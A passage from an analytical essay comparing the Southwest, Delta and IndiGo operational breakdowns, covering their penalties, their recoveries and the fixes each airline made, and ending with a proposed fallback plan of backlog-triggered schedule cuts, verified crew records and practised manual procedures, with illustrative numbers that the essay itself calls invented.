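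- **Flight information.** More than a million passengers did not receive prompt notice of a cancellation, diversion or long delay.
- **Refunds.** Thousands of passengers received refunds late. A refund website treated a request as invalid if the customer typed the letter O instead of a zero in the booking code. It showed no error message, so people waited for money that nobody was processing.

The refund website had a check but no next step when the check failed. Gates in a recovery process could have the same flaw.

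The penalty was $140 million, of which Southwest had to pay $35 million in cash. The department offset the rest with credit for $90 million in future vouchers and for the loyalty points Southwest had already given passengers. Southwest denied breaking any rule and said it had settled to end the matter. It argued that call volume was unprecedented, that most passengers received updates at least four hours before departure, and that a refund is not due until the customer supplies accurate details.

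Sources differ slightly on the number of flights affected. The order gives over 16,900 flights "cancelled or significantly delayed", the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023) gives 16,900 cancellations, and Murray gives 16,700 cancellations.

### Delta: restarted computers with old information

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta stopped flying while its systems were offline. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to its stock-market filing (reproduced in Board Cybersecurity, 2024).

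Delta's staff had to repair the computers by hand, and OPB's *Delta's CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024) reports that they reset 40,000 servers. But a restarted computer still has the information it had when it crashed, and hundreds of flights may have changed since then. Delta said on 22 July that its applications needed extra time to synchronise after the restart. The system that puts a full crew on each flight needed the most time and the most manual help.

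*An update to Delta customers from CEO Ed Bastian* said that a crew-tracking tool could not process the unprecedented number of changes. Suppose the system crashed and Delta cancelled a pilot's flight from Boston to Atlanta. When the system restarts, it may list her in Atlanta, ready for an afternoon departure, while she is in a hotel in Boston. With many such errors across the airline, Delta cannot tell which flights have crews. Delta said it had enough crew members throughout.

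The other large US airlines had to stop flying on the same morning. Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder* compares their recoveries:

| Airline | Recovery | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| American | Largely recovered by the same evening | 51 mainline flights the next day |
| United | Three days | More than 1,400 in total |
| Delta | Five days | About 7,000 in total |

American's chief executive said afterwards that an airline must keep track of its crews as well as its aircraft, and act quickly to keep its ability to recover. That fits what happened at Delta, but American gave no details, and there are other possible explanations. Delta said 60% of its most important applications ran on Windows, including backups. Daniel Stecher of IBS Software, which sells systems to airlines, suggested that the experience of the people on shift that night may also have mattered.

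Delta's public messages don't identify who decided how many flights to cancel. Bastian's first message describes the initial pause and then further cancellations on Sunday while teams worked on the systems, but it doesn't mention a planned reduction over several days like Southwest's. Delta seems to have regained control as staff brought the crew system up to date and moved crews and aircraft back into position. Delta's *July 2024 operation* (2024) reported 48 cancellations for Wednesday 24 July as of 16:30, and Thursday began with none.

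### Who was responsible for Delta's five days

Delta blames CrowdStrike for the crew-tracking failure as well as the crash, because the disruption sent a large amount of incomplete data to the tracking system. Microsoft's lawyer replied that Delta, unlike its competitors, had apparently not modernised its technology. A Delta executive said in 2023 that another company, Kyndryl, serviced the crew-tracking system. CrowdStrike and Microsoft also criticised Delta for refusing their offers of help, according to ASIS International.

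Delta sued CrowdStrike three months after the outage. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* reports that a judge in Georgia allowed much of the case to continue in May 2025, including the claim of gross negligence. The ruling did not decide who was at fault. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the court to find the case weak or limit damages to a few million dollars, according to 2LT. Delta puts its losses at $550 million before fuel savings. Delta must also defend a class action by passengers who say it wrongly refused them full refunds.

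CrowdStrike could be responsible for the crash and Delta for part of the slow recovery. Although an airline can't prevent every supplier's mistake, it can control how long it takes to locate its crews afterward.

### IndiGo: a schedule with too few spare pilots

IndiGo's breakdown began with a rule change that the airline knew was coming. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), had tightened its duty-time rules to reduce fatigue. The new rules raised pilots' weekly rest from 36 to 48 hours and cut the night landings they could make from six to two. The last of these rules took effect on 1 November 2025.

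A limit on night landings can greatly increase the number of pilots an airline needs. Suppose an aircraft lands three times between midnight and 06:00. One crew could fly all three flights under the old limit, but the new limit requires a second crew, rested and waiting at the right airport.

Whether an airline can cope with the new limits depends on its pilot reserves. As a hypothetical example, if the limits cut the hours that pilots can work by 5%, an airline with 8% of its pilot hours in reserve can still fly its normal schedule, but one with 3% is short of pilots before anyone falls ill. A solver can only choose which flights to leave without a crew.

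Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* reports that IndiGo had not adjusted its pilots' rosters to the new limits, and puts cancellations between 1 and 9 December at about 4,500. On the three worst days, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed another 1,852 (Business Today, 2026).

The DGCA's four-member inquiry blamed "over-optimisation", poor preparation for the new rules, deficient software support, and weaknesses in management and operational control. FlightGlobal reports that the committee found an "overriding focus" on getting the most out of crews, aircraft and the network. The Tribune adds that managers failed to notice the flaws in their planning and kept too little in reserve.

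Some of the four questions have no public answer for IndiGo. The committee submitted a confidential report, according to ETV Bharat's *DGCA Panel Submits Report On IndiGo Flight Disruption* (2025), and the DGCA's published findings don't specify what was wrong with the software or how much work staff had to do by hand. There is no sign that the software lost track of crews, as the software at Southwest and Delta did.

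IndiGo could have planned a smaller schedule before November. The regulator later cut its winter schedule by 10%, according to The Siasat Daily's *2025 IndiGo crisis*. Deccan Chronicle reports that IndiGo had also asked for until 10 February 2026 to comply with the duty limits. The recovery therefore probably depended partly on flying less and partly on delaying some of the new limits.

IndiGo (2026) disclosed fines totalling 222 million rupees ($2.45 million), most of that for 68 days of continued non-compliance. The DGCA also cautioned the chief executive and ordered the airline to remove the senior vice president in charge of the operations control centre from operational duties, according to The Wire.

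IndiGo said it would take full account of the orders and respond in a "thoughtful and timely manner", according to IANS's *Govt imposes Rs 22.20 crore penalty on IndiGo for Dec flight fiasco*. Aviation consultant Mark Martin thought the airline's punishment was light, Outlook Business reported. The fines come to less than $1,000 for each flight cancelled on the three worst days, so lost revenue was probably a stronger deterrent. The DGCA also opened an inquiry into its own conduct.

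### What the airlines changed afterwards

Southwest has published the most. It scheduled an upgrade to its crew software for 10 February 2023, the day after the Senate hearing. Watterson said the upgrade had passed two rounds of testing and would keep working if the same event happened again. The airline also improved the tools crews use to message schedulers, arranged for extra staff to help at the first sign of a backlog, and reorganised the teams involved. These changes address the union's complaints quite directly, although Watterson still considered winter equipment the larger task.

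By late 2025 Southwest had spent over $1 billion on its operations, including $112.4 million on its control centre. Part of that paid for better software to recover aircraft and crew schedules. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), the department credited this spending against the last $11 million of the cash penalty. It pointed to Southwest's position among the ten largest US airlines:

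| | 2022 | First nine months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuality | 6th | 3rd |
| Share of flights completed | 8th | 3rd |

The department's belief that the investment caused the improvement is plausible, but rankings mostly measure performance on ordinary days. Southwest was already third for punctuality in January 2023, before it could have spent much of the money. It had also performed well shortly before the breakdown, when it was completing 99.1% of its flights. A proper test would be another week in which thousands of crew assignments change at short notice, or a realistic simulation of one. Southwest got through a nationwide failure of an FAA pilot-notice system in January 2023, but that was before the crew software upgrade.

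Delta had fewer than 100 cancellations in the week after it recovered. This shows that the system was working again, but not that it would survive another crash. In its July 2024 messages, Delta described repairing the existing crew tool and did not announce a replacement. Little public evidence shows how Delta has prepared for a similar backlog since then.

IndiGo had to provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the DGCA releases in stages as it verifies reforms. The release of 150 million of this depends on IndiGo upgrading its digital systems and resilience within nine months. It would be most useful for the DGCA to verify how much pilot time IndiGo has in reserve on a busy day, since better software would not have supplied the missing crews.

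### A backlog that triggers a schedule cut

The three cases suggest a fallback with three parts: a backlog level at which the airline deliberately cuts its schedule, a verified record of where crews are, and manual procedures that staff have practised. This fallback is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose crew schedulers can repair 120 assignments an hour and a storm breaks 150 an hour. The backlog grows by 30 every hour, much like the queue of escalated decisions described earlier. After eight hours, 240 assignments are waiting, and schedulers take two hours to reach a new one. If crews' next flights typically leave within two hours, the solver will be working from many records of flights that have already left or been cancelled, as Southwest's was.

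Now suppose a schedule cut reduces new problems to 40 an hour. The schedulers can clear 80 more than arrive, but the cut itself changes 300 assignments. The time to catch up is

(backlog + 300) / 80 hours

| Backlog when the airline cuts | Wait for a new change | Time to catch up after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 hour | About 5 hours |
| 240 | 2 hours | About 7 hours |
| 2,400 | 20 hours | About 34 hours |

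At 30 an hour, the backlog takes just over three days to reach 2,400. In practice it would probably grow faster, because crews who wait too long run out of duty time and need replacing. In this example the airline should make its cuts when the backlog is around 120, while the records are still useful.

Managers will be reluctant to cancel flights that might have operated. If an unnecessary cut costs €2 million and a collapse costs €50 million, a cut that reliably prevents the collapse is worthwhile once the chance of collapse exceeds 4%. The duty manager should have written authority to make cuts up to a stated size, and a named executive should be on call to approve larger ones. Otherwise the backlog keeps growing while people work out who can decide.

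Which flights an airline cancels also affects its recovery. Murray's criticism suggests keeping a flight if its crew and aircraft are confirmed to be at the same airport, even if the crew system lists the flight as uncrewed. Cancelling a whole round trip is easier to recover from than cancelling only the outward flight, because it leaves the aircraft and crew where their next flight starts.

This trigger would not have prevented IndiGo's shortage, which began in the planning stage. For a rule change, the airline can check the next month's roster against the new limits and, if its reserves fall below a set level, decide to reduce the schedule weeks before passengers reach the airport.

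### Finding the crews

A verified crew record needs each person's location, the time their last duty ended, whether they have somewhere to rest, and when somebody last confirmed these facts. Location alone isn't enough, because a pilot at the aircraft can't help if she has been on duty for 15 hours.

The quickest way to find crew members is usually to ask them. If an airline needs to find 3,000 people and has 25 staff making five-minute calls, calling everyone takes ten hours, by which time the first answers are out of date. If 80% reply to an automatic message, staff need to call only the other 600, which takes two hours.

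The solver should then treat unconfirmed crews as unavailable. The airline will cancel some flights it could have operated, but the flights it keeps are much more likely to leave.

The record also has to survive whatever broke the main system, which the backup at NATS did not. A separate service that saves a copy of the crew list every 15 minutes would be more useful than a second copy of the crew system. After a crash, staff would start from a list at most 15 minutes old and ask each person what had changed.

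### Practising without the software

Many Southwest employees volunteered to help the crew schedulers during the breakdown. Volunteers can call crews and book hotels with little training, but working out who may legally fly takes practice. Murray asked for full-scale simulations involving front-line staff.

An airline could simulate a storm for one shift with the crew software switched off. Staff would have to find crews, check their remaining hours and assign them to flights using the saved list. The exercise would measure how many assignments they can repair in an hour. If they manage 45 instead of the expected 120, the airline has to cut the schedule earlier and cancel more flights.

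Even with practice, people can't run a full schedule by hand, so the airline needs reduced schedules prepared in advance, perhaps at half and one third of normal size. Short round trips from crew bases suit these schedules best, because most crews then finish the day at home and don't need a hotel. Controllers can add flights back as the backlog shrinks, starting with those whose crews have confirmed where they are.
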